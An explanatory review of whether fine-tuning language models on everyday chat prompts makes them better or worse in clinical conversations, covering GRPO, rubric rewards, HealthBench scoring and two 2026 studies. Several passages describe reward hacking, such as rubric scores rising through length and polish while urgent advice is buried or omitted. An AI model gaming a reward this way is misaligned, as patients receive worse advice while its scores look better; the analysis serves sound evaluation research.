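# Does fine-tuning on general chat make language models more or less reliable in clinical conversations?

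## What does it mean for chat training to carry over to clinical conversations?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, go through several stages of training before the public uses them. In a late stage, developers commonly have the model reply to everyday requests, such as writing a cover letter, fixing a bug in a script, or plotting a short story. They score the replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Patients and clinicians then bring medical questions to the same model. Whether training on everyday requests makes the medical answers more or less reliable is an empirical question, and most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

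Suppose a 58-year-old man tells such a model that his chest has felt tight since lunch, and asks which antacid to buy. The model could treat this as a shopping question and compare antacids, or as a medical question and ask whether the tightness spreads to his arm or jaw, and whether he is sweating or short of breath. In his second message he mentions that his left arm feels heavy, though his wife thinks he slept on it. In his third he asks whether he can wait until Monday. By now, telling him to call an ambulance matters more than anything else in the reply. The training rewarded clear, thorough, friendly help with tasks such as emails and scripts. Those qualities may help him, or they may lead the model to write a long, well-organised answer about heartburn instead of telling him to call an ambulance.

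### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every reply it could give to a prompt. Researchers who train models with rewards call such a model a policy. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) defines the aim of this training as finding the parameters that maximize the expected reward, which is the average reward over the prompts in the training set and the policy's replies to them. Reward-driven fine-tuning searches for those parameters, starting from a model that already works, called the original policy.

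The objective contains only prompts and a reward. If the prompts are general chat prompts, meaning everyday requests that nobody picked for a profession or subject, any change in the model's medical answers is a side effect. This side effect is called transfer, and it can make those answers better or worse. To detect it, researchers need an out-of-domain test, which uses a kind of material that the fine-tuning did not target.

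The reward itself can come from human preferences. People compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a number that predicts their choices. In the usual version, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Bhaskar and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences, together with 7,500 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The weakness of this approach is that the number arrives without reasons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, warn that reward models tend to fit surface features such as length and formatting.

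Developers can also have a strong language model judge each reply as a whole, instead of using human comparisons. In the simplest version that Gunjal and colleagues tried, the model scores each reply from 1 to 10, and they rescale the score to between 0 and 1. This is inexpensive, but it still reduces everything about a reply to one unexplained number.

A rubric spells the reasons out. It is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and a verifier (a model that checks replies during training) answers yes or no to each. Gunjal and colleagues combine the answers in a weighted average:

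R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are worded so that a reply earns credit for avoiding them. Their medical policies trained on medical prompts, so their results are not direct evidence about chat training. Two studies that did train on everyday prompts handle the weights differently. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, let the model that writes the rubric assign weights of 1, 2 or 3, while Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, count every criterion equally. Some rubrics also list faults with negative weights. For each fault a reply avoids, the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026)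 adds the absolute value of that fault's weight. It then divides the total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

The man with the tight chest shows how the choice of weights affects the score. An invented rubric for his case has four criteria: the reply tells him to call an ambulance (essential, 1.0), asks about sweating and breathlessness (important, 0.7), explains what can cause a tight chest (optional, 0.3), and avoids declaring the pain harmless (pitfall, 0.9). A two-sentence reply that tells him to call an ambulance and avoids false reassurance earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. A long reply that asks, explains and avoids false reassurance but never mentions an ambulance earns the same score. With equal weights, the long reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.50. Adding up the criteria this way lets small merits make up for a large omission,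 which does little harm when the prompt is about a cover letter. It also allows one form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for.

### One step of GRPO, worked through

Most of the studies on this question use rewards to update the model through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO compares the rewards of several replies to the same prompt. PPO, an older standard method, instead trains an additional large network to estimate the expected reward and compares the actual reward with that estimate.

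Suppose a user asks for an email to a landlord requesting a heating repair. The policy writes four replies, and the rubric or reward model gives them rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The group mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

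| Reply | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Effect on the reply's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 | falls strongly |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 | falls slightly |
| C | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 | rises slightly |
| D | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 | rises strongly |

The exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes about the method in general. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of 0.258 and shrinks the advantages to ±1.16 and ±0.39, without changing their signs or order. Real runs use larger groups. Yang and colleagues use eight replies per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* uses 64.

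The update then raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in replies C and D and lowers it in A and B. Clipping limits the change by removing the gain from pushing a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its previous value, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

Several features of this arithmetic matter for medical safety. Advantages are relative, so when all four replies are poor, the least poor one still becomes more likely. Rewards of 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would have produced the same table. Small differences can also count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give practically the same advantages, because the division stretches a narrow spread to the standard width. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts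 on which the replies barely differ. It reports a proposal to drop the division, although this would give less weight to hard prompts that the model answers correctly only occasionally. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

The basic form of GRPO also gives every token in a reply the same advantage. If a reply is excellent apart from one bad sentence, training therefore reinforces that sentence too, unless competing replies without it score higher often enough to correct for this. This is tolerable for a task like writing an email to a landlord.

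### Where the chat prompts come from

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to two chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, to anyone who agreed to the collection and sharing of their transcripts. The public release contains 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages, collected from about 205,000 IP addresses between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024. About 41% of the conversations have more than one exchange. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 478,498 English transcripts in the dataset.

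Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of 1,000 conversations and found that 61.9% involved help with writing, including creative writing. Another 13.6% involved analysis and the explanation of decisions, while coding, factual questions and mathematics each made up between 6% and 7%. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, so anyone who trains on the data has to choose what to include. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, has huge spikes in daily traffic late in the collection period, apparently from activity that was not conversation, and the paper leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards. It therefore matters which release a study sampled from, and how.

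Fu and colleagues trained on 2,000 WildChat prompts and Yang and colleagues on about the same number, roughly 0.2% of the original release. Even samples this small may contain some medicine. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, for people seeking health information and kept about 11,000 conversations. That is around 0.5% of the two collections combined, and probably an underestimate, since they discarded everything not in English and removed duplicates. At that rate, a random draw of 2,000 prompts would include about ten health questions. That is too few to count as medical training, but enough that clinical conversations would not be entirely out-of-domain.

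### Three claims about transfer

The claim that chat training "transfers" to medicine can mean at least three things, and readers often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

- **The average clinical score rises.** After fine-tuning on chat, the policy scores higher on a clinical test than the original policy did.
- **The reward that wins on chat also wins on clinical material.** Among several rewards under comparison, the one that yields the best chat policy yields the best clinical policy too.
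- **Serious failures do not become more frequent.** Over many conversations and repeated attempts, the policy misses an emergency or gives dangerous advice no more often than before.

Only the claim about serious failures concerns reliability, meaning how rarely a model fails badly rather than how well it does on average. A model's average score can rise while it becomes less reliable. For example, in a test of 100 conversations, the original model might score 0.50 in 98 and zero in two because of dangerous omissions, for an average of 0.49. After fine-tuning, it might score 0.60 in 95 and zero in five for the same reason. Its average would rise to 0.57, but the number of conversations with dangerous omissions would more than double.

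Which reward works best is another separate claim. Every reward could lower the clinical score while the rewards kept the same order as on chat, and that would still be useful to a developer choosing between them. The rewards could also all raise the clinical score but rank differently than they did on chat.

Yang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both tested their chat-trained policies on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Both report average scores under several rewards. These averages can be used to rank the rewards, but they don't show how often serious failures occur. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a rubric score can rise while performance falls on separate physician-written criteria about getting the decision right. In one reply, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.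 That paper's medical policies were trained on medical prompts, however, so its results are not evidence about chat training.

### What sets clinical dialogue apart

Someone who wants a cover letter generally knows what should go into it, but a patient often leaves out an important detail because they don't know it matters. Paruchuri and colleagues found that user messages in their health conversations averaged 24 tokens. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 296 for WildChat as a whole, though some very long messages raise that figure. The model has to ask for the missing facts, and chat training may well make it less likely to do so. Yang and colleagues, for example, instruct a model to write criteria that cover the requested deliverable, the explicit constraints and the content of a correct answer, and a reply that consists of a well-chosen question supplies little of this.

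Existing models have room to improve on this point. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric encounters, human experts scored 4.25 for interviewing professionalism, which reflects efficient and goal-directed questioning, while the best language models scored 3.72. The best models scored higher on expressed empathy, with 2.16 against 1.22 for the experts.

Clinical conversations also differ from general chat in urgency. Few everyday requests have a hidden deadline, but in medicine the most important part of an answer may be how soon to act. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the product advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to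 an emergency department. Those 64 responses covered only two conditions, and a worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product made no such error in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. It missed emergencies where the danger showed in how the illness was progressing. In the asthma case, it mentioned the rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, in its explanation but then discounted it.

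Other products do better on other cases but are still far from perfect. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded benchmarking study of respiratory questions, found advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. Neither of these studies compared a model before and after fine-tuning, so they describe important failures but don't show what causes them.

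Errors in clinical conversations also differ in severity, since keeping a person with respiratory failure at home can kill them, while sending a healthy person to a doctor wastes time and money. The more serious error is often an omission. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested models on cases drawn from physicians' real requests for specialist advice, with specialists rating each possible action for benefit and harm. Following the model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, and they are hard to spot for readers who don't already know what the reply should have included.

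This last difficulty weakens a safeguard that ordinary chat usually has, which is that users can check the reply themselves. Someone who asked for an email can read it and judge whether it will do, and someone who asked for a script can see whether it runs. The man with the tight chest cannot check the advice this way, and with a consumer product no clinician reviews it for him. Physicians are better placed, but Wu and colleagues caution that when a model is usually right, its remaining errors can be easier to accept unnoticed. Experience with the product is also an unreliable guide if its behaviour depends on details irrelevant to the danger. In a case Ramaswamy and colleagues described, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only the symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when they added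 normal laboratory results.

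## How is a clinical conversation scored?

Patients can rarely check medical advice themselves, so a test of that advice needs people who can. OpenAI built HealthBench, released in May 2025, with the help of 262 physicians from 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations in several languages, some with members of the public and some with health professionals. Each conversation has its own rubric, and BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios* reports 48,562 distinct criteria in total. The conversations are synthetic and contain no real patient data (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *HealthBench-Psych*).

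Every HealthBench conversation ends with a user message. The tested model receives the whole transcript, including any earlier replies, and writes the next reply, and the grader scores only that reply. If HealthBench included the man with the tight chest, the model would receive his three messages and the two earlier replies, and its score would depend on what it told him about waiting until Monday. It would get no credit for questions it might have asked after his first message. He would also never answer a question it asked now, so studying how a model questions a patient and responds to the answers requires a simulated patient.

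### Scoring one reply by hand

Each criterion is worth a set number of points, positive for something the reply should contain and negative for an error or a danger. It also belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness (whether the reply fits this user's situation), communication quality and instruction following. Some axes have many more criteria than others. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 of the conversations for Japan, and in that version 43% of the criteria are for completeness, 29% for accuracy, 7% for communication quality and 4% for instruction following.

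The score for one reply is

score = (points of all criteria the reply meets) / (sum of the positive points)

A negative criterion counts as "met" when the reply commits the fault, and its points then reduce the numerator. The denominator includes only positive criteria. A perfect reply therefore scores 1, but a bad one can score below 0, unlike the training rewards described earlier, which stay between 0 and 1.

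One HealthBench user has had mild pain in the left ear for a couple of days and mentions having "standard ear drops from the pharmacy". *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) reproduces two of the criteria for this case. One gives credit for explaining possible causes, and the other penalises recommending the drops without finding out what they are. The other two criteria below, all the point values and the model's reply are invented. Suppose the model answers: "Mild ear pain usually comes from an infection, earwax or swimmer's ear. Use the drops you have, and see a doctor if you get a fever or any discharge."

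| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains common causes of mild ear pain | +5 | yes | +5 |
| Names symptoms that call for a doctor | +7 | yes | +7 |
| Asks what the drops are | +8 | no | 0 |
| Recommends the drops without knowing what they are | −8 | yes | −8 |

The reply earns 4 of 20 possible points, or 0.20. Without the advice about fever and discharge, it would earn −3, or −0.15. A reply that only asked "Which drops do you have?" would score 0.40, twice as much. A physician's rubric can therefore reward a good question if the physician included it.

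Models often fail to ask for missing information. One HealthBench criterion requires the reply to seek the most useful missing information. In a guide for developers, OpenAI (2025) reports that this criterion applied to 53 conversations in HealthBench-Hard, the hardest fifth of the test, and that its GPT-4.1 model met it in nine. In one failure, a user whose knee clicked on the stairs demanded a definite cause, "no if or maybe". The model named roughened cartilage as the most likely cause and listed others, but did not ask about pain, swelling or past injuries. GPT-4.1's published score is 0.48 on the full HealthBench and 0.16 on HealthBench-Hard. Flathers and colleagues reran the hard set and got 0.157.

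### How well does the grader agree with physicians?

Physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model, originally GPT-4.1, applies them. In each call, the model receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met", so a rubric with eleven criteria takes eleven calls.

OpenAI checked these verdicts against physicians' verdicts using macro F1. For each verdict, "met" or "unmet", F1 combines precision (how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict) with recall (the share of physicians' verdicts of that kind that it matches). Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, which, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. Physicians judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44 because it would never find an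 unmet criterion.

As a grader, GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether the same reply met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians. The grader is about as reliable as another physician, which is a modest standard given how often physicians disagree.

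The physicians disagreed most often about whether a reply sought the right context (30.0% of cases), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%). Clinical conversations differ from everyday chat especially in these two areas. Differences in strictness between physicians explained very little of the variation. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked information or used ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer, more complete test cases might therefore reduce some of the disagreement, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variance.

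Random grading errors largely cancel out over a thousand conversations, but a consistently strict or lenient grader shifts the average score. Flathers and colleagues had three models grade the same replies from 20 systems. The three rankings were nearly identical, but Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 0.077 above the overall average and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 0.045 below it. Changing the grader can therefore move a score by about 0.12 even when the replies stay the same, so a comparison before and after fine-tuning means little unless the same grader scores both. The effects that researchers need to detect may be much smaller than 0.12. When Bablani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on HealthBench's own prompts, its score rose from 0.169 to 0.193, although that was medical training rather than general chat.

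### Clipping

Clipping replaces any score below zero with zero and any score above one with one. The result depends heavily on when this happens. In the official procedure, the software averages the conversation scores first, including negative ones, and clips only the mean, so a very bad reply's negative score counts in full.

This procedure often gives weak models a score of zero. Bablani and colleagues report that the official HealthBench-Hard score clips to zero for almost every method they tried on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When training methods all score zero, the scores can't be used to compare them. Yang and colleagues, whose chat-trained policies have only 3 to 7 billion parameters, changed the scoring to avoid such zeros. They calculate a separate score for each conversation on each axis and clip it to between 0 and 1 before averaging.

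This separates the methods, but it also removes information about harm. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the replies to two conversations, improving one and making the other dangerous:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Second conversation | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| True mean | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Mean after clipping each score | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The clipped mean rises even though the true mean falls sharply. The official procedure would report 0.05. Clipping each score at zero also favours erratic models in general, because once a reply's score reaches zero, further harm doesn't lower it. If two replies move from 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.5 and −0.3, the true mean stays at 0.1, but the clipped mean rises to 0.25.

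Yang and colleagues make two other changes that affect what their averages mean. They leave a conversation out of an axis's average if it offers no positive points on that axis, so a fault that a physician listed only as a penalty there can go uncounted. They also weight the five axes equally, so instruction following counts as much as completeness, which has more than ten times as many criteria in the Japanese version.

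The study's figures therefore can't be compared with official ones. By its method, the small open model Qwen3-4B scores 35.73 out of 100 on HealthBench-Hard before any chat training, while GPT-4.1's official score corresponds to 16. This gap doesn't show that the small model gives better medical advice. Comparisons between policies within the study are fairer because the same rules apply to all of them, and their ranking might well stay the same without clipping. Readers can't check this from the published averages, because those leave out the negative scores.

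### The worst of k replies

Even an unclipped mean describes average quality, and a patient receives one particular reply. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a sound answer in the morning and a dangerous one in the afternoon. The worst-of-k measure captures this. The researcher collects k replies to the same conversation, keeps the lowest score, and averages these minimums over all M conversations:

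worst-of-k = (1/M) × Σ min(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applies the measure to 60 cases with ten replies each. It draws k of the ten replies at random and plots how the result falls as k grows.

A model might score 0.6 on nine of ten replies to a question and −0.4 on the tenth, for a mean of 0.5. A random draw of k of these replies includes the bad one with probability k/10, so the expected worst-of-k score is 0.6 − k/10, which is 0.4 for two replies, 0.1 for five and −0.4 for all ten. A model that scores 0.45 every time has a lower mean but a higher expected worst-of-k score from k = 2 onward. If each score were clipped at zero, the first model's worst-of-10 score would be 0 instead of −0.4, which would hide how bad its worst reply is.

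A low worst-of-k score can also result from a grading error. When Hisada and colleagues graded the same replies against the same criteria a second time, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. Grading more replies per conversation gives such an error more chances to produce the lowest score. A low worst-of-k is therefore a reason to read the replies in question, ideally with a physician.

Another way to score models is to count their severe penalties. Unlike a mean score, this count measures how often something went badly wrong, and good replies elsewhere cannot offset it. In the Japanese version, the top commercial models incurred between 34 and 42 penalties of 8 to 10 points, and the smaller open and Japanese models incurred between 74 and 95.

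### HealthBench Professional and current scores

In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers what clinicians ask of a chatbot at work. Its 525 cases fall into three areas: consultation about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to *HealthBench Professional*, physicians wrote the conversations using ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff, and at least three physicians wrote and finalized each rubric. As in the original test, the model writes only the next reply. The scoring still clips only the final mean, but it now adjusts for length because long replies can sway automated graders.

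The cases are deliberately hard. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third came from physicians trying to expose weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (The Decoder) reports that, at launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. These results call for some caution because OpenAI built the test and ran its own product on it, although it also chose cases that its own models found difficult. The physicians' score measures how well their written answers matched a rubric, not how well they treat patients.

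Newer models have since taken the test. The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, collected eight replies per case from each of 22 models and averaged the 4,200 grades. The same grades could yield a worst-of-8 score at no further cost. The collaboration also broke the results down by type of expertise for the ten models that ranked highest across its five medical tests. Five of them appear here:

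| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decision-making | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 57.5 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 |
| Median of all ten | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 |

All ten models scored highest on patient communication, but a high score there did not guarantee high scores in other categories. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored close to the leader on communication but 26 points below it on safety and ethics. Some of these gaps may be due to categories having few tasks, and the collaboration notes that knowing the number of tasks in each category would make such comparisons clearer.

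The original HealthBench no longer separates current models well, so the collaboration dropped it from its index after rerunning it on eight of them. Flathers and colleagues found something similar in August 2026 on the 610 conversations about mental health, where five leading models scored between 0.610 and 0.627, a statistical tie. The hard conversations leave more room for improvement, with a best score of 0.415 on the 119 that concern mental health. In three model families, the newest release scored lower on the mental health set than the one before it, although one of these gaps was marginal. General progress evidently doesn't guarantee progress on mental health conversations, but releases differ in too many ways to attribute the lower scores to any particular stage of training.

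### Are the criteria themselves sound?

Shah, who works with a separate collection of medical tests called MedHELM, told Fierce Healthcare at HealthBench's launch that grading each reply against physicians' criteria was "a very good way" to evaluate models (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). Later critics focus on where the criteria come from. *GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians wrote and weighted them without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence. A high score may therefore reflect the opinions of the physicians who wrote the rubric more than clinical guidelines.

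Hisada and colleagues report that when Japanese physicians went through the 79 conversations line by line, more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics, not from translation. One criterion deducted 8 points for first-aid instructions that were desirable. One rubric both gave 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for it, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria that nobody reconciled.

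Other criteria are valid only in the country they were written for. In a chest-pain case originally from Brazil, Claude Opus 5.5 told a Japanese user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The reply scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, which required a Brazilian number, and 0.84 under the adapted rubric. Of 54 replies from 18 models, three from each, none met the translated criterion about calling an ambulance, while 48 met the adapted one.

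The overall ranking of the models nevertheless changed little between the two versions, because many of the errors affected all models alike or cancelled out. This is somewhat reassuring for studies that compare a model before and after fine-tuning, since they use the same faulty criteria both times. It is less reassuring for rare, dangerous replies, because a single criterion with the wrong sign can make one look safe. Flathers and colleagues warn against treating HealthBench scores as evidence that a model is safe for mental health support or crisis response.

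## Do models trained on ordinary chat prompts get better at clinical conversations?

Models trained on ordinary chat prompts do improve on average, usually by less than three points out of 100. The evidence covers only small models and comes mainly from two papers from July 2026. In each, researchers trained models on about 2,000 WildChat prompts and tested them on HealthBench-Hard. Both papers propose a new way of writing rubrics and use the health test to show that the new rubrics also help outside everyday chat.

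### Five rewards, three models

Yang and colleagues started from three open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B (3B means 3 billion parameters). They trained a separate copy of each model with each of five rewards, for 15 trained models in total. Every reward used a rubric that a language model wrote for the prompt before training began, and GPT-4.1-mini checked responses against that rubric. The rewards differed in how the rubric was produced.

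In the simplest version, Direct, the model lists its criteria in a single pass. TICK and RocketEval also produce a checklist in one pass but use more carefully designed instructions. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares strong replies with one another and adds criteria that distinguish them.

Yang and colleagues propose testing each candidate criterion twice. First, a model writes a reply that meets the criterion and edits it to break the criterion, and a judge who sees only the task must prefer the original. Then the model writes the best reply it can that breaks the criterion and edits it to comply, and the judge must prefer the edited version. The second test removes unnecessary criteria. For a question about which of four numbers is prime, one criterion required checking the options in at least two steps. It passed the first test because the edit had removed the whole justification along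 with the steps, but it failed the second because a one-step justification was just as good.

Training ran through the prompts three times in batches of 128, so each policy received fewer than 50 updates. GPT-4.1 then graded the replies to HealthBench-Hard against the physicians' criteria. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 25.11 | 29.01 | 35.73 |
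| Direct | 25.87 | 29.78 | 36.61 |
| TICK | 25.60 | 28.65 | 36.96 |
| RocketEval | 26.74 | 30.43 | 37.45 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 26.92 | 31.66 | 37.14 |
| Two-trial method | 27.54 | 31.84 | 37.72 |

Fourteen of the 15 trained policies beat their original, and the median change was a gain of 1.4 points. The exception was the 7B model trained with TICK, whose scores for accuracy, completeness and context awareness rose a little while its instruction following fell from 41.99 to 38.16. This scoring weights all five axes equally. The same policy improved on every chat measure in the paper, so better chat scores do not guarantee better health scores.

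With 15 policies and five axes, the paper reports 75 axis scores, and eight of them are lower than the original policy's. Four of the eight concern instruction following, three communication quality and one accuracy. Completeness and context awareness rose in every policy. The two-trial method improved all five axes on all three models, but by very different amounts:

| Axis | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
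|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Communication quality | +3.8 | +4.7 | +2.8 |
| Completeness | +3.5 | +5.4 | +3.3 |
| Context awareness | +1.1 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| Instruction following | +2.2 | +2.3 | +2.1 |

Completeness and communication quality together account for 61% to 71% of each model's gain. After training, the replies covered more of what the physicians wanted and read better, but they were hardly more accurate. A longer reply can meet more criteria for completeness without containing fewer mistakes. The reward with the best average did not always raise accuracy the most. On the 7B model, RocketEval raised accuracy by 2.2 points, more than four times as much as the two-trial method.

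### How do the gains compare with those on chat?

The improvement looks far larger on chat. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's replies to 805 everyday instructions with GPT-4-Turbo's replies, and reports how often a judge prefers the tested model. The 7B policy trained with the two-trial method rose from 27.79% to 47.07%, a gain of 19 points, while its HealthBench-Hard average rose by less than three points. This difference does not necessarily mean that most of the benefit is limited to chat.

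That conclusion depends too heavily on the choice of test. Judges in such comparisons tend to favour longer replies, and the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval shows the win rate rising from 29.08% to 38.54%, about half the unadjusted rise. A win rate also magnifies small differences, because a slight improvement can turn many narrow defeats into narrow wins. BiGGen-Bench, which covers 77 kinds of general task, is more like HealthBench because a grader scores each reply on its own against criteria written for the task. The three policies gained 2.4, 2.6 and 2.1 points out of 100 on BiGGen-Bench, and 2.4, 2.8 and 2.0 on HealthBench-Hard. The two scales are not the same, but these figures don't suggest that the benefit was smaller in medicine.

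Win rates can rise without any clinical gain. *Chasing the Tail* compares two reward models on health prompts, one trained only on the policy's own replies and the other also on replies from a stronger model. The policy trained with the second reward model had a higher win rate (30.7% versus 26.8%) but nearly the same HealthBench score (0.303 versus 0.304). According to the paper, the extra replies taught the reward model to favor superficial features that judges prefer.

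Yang and colleagues' results give firmer support to a different claim about transfer, that the reward that works best for chat also works best for health. For all three models, the reward with the highest length-adjusted AlpacaEval score also had the highest HealthBench-Hard score. All five rewards rank in the same order on both tests for the 7B and 4B models, and only Direct and RocketEval change places for the 3B model. Rankings on other chat tests match the health ranking less closely, especially for the 4B model, where the rewards' scores are close together.

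### Rubrics from five roles

Fu and colleagues trained only one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 2,000 WildChat questions. They reasoned that a single evaluator overlooks things, so they had GPT-4o write criteria in five roles, as a user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. They pooled the criteria, dropped exact duplicates, and used another model, gpt-oss-120b, as the verifier. For comparison, they trained three more copies, one with criteria from a single evaluator that had seen a sample reply, one with criteria from a single evaluator that had not, and one with the method from *Chasing the Tail*.

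| Axis | Original policy | Single evaluator, no sample | Single evaluator, with sample | *Chasing the Tail* | Five roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21.5 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 | 24.3 |
| Communication quality | 40.6 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| Completeness | 14.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| Context awareness | 16.9 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 13.1 | 20.5 |
| Instruction following | 34.0 | 30.9 | 35.5 | 35.9 | 42.0 |
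| Average | 25.6 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 27.0 | 32.1 |

All four policies improved on average. The policy trained with the five roles scored 6.5 points higher than the original policy and 3.4 points higher than the policy trained with the strongest single evaluator. The four rewards ranked in the same order on health as on BiGGen-Bench, where the five-role policy led by 1.7 points.

The five roles' 3.4-point lead over the single evaluator with a sample reply comes from communication quality, where they scored 12 points higher, and instruction following, where they scored 6.5 points higher. Physicians wrote few criteria for these two axes, but the average in the table weights all five axes equally. The single evaluator scored higher on accuracy and completeness. If each axis were weighted by its share of the criteria in the Japanese version of the test, the five roles' lead would shrink to about half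 a point, and their gain over the original policy would shrink from 6.5 points to about 4.4.

This calculation is rough, because the Japanese version is small and the number of points each criterion carries also matters. But it shows which results depend on the weighting. Under the same proportions, the gains from Yang and colleagues' two-trial method hardly change, and the one loss in their table, for the 7B model with TICK, becomes a gain of about 0.9.

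Training with the *Chasing the Tail* reward raised the model's average score but lowered its context awareness from 16.9 to 13.1, a drop of more than a fifth. Its communication quality rose by eight points, so its replies read better but suited the patient less well. Yang and colleagues trained the same starting model with the same kind of reward and found no such drop in context awareness, so the method may not reliably cause it.

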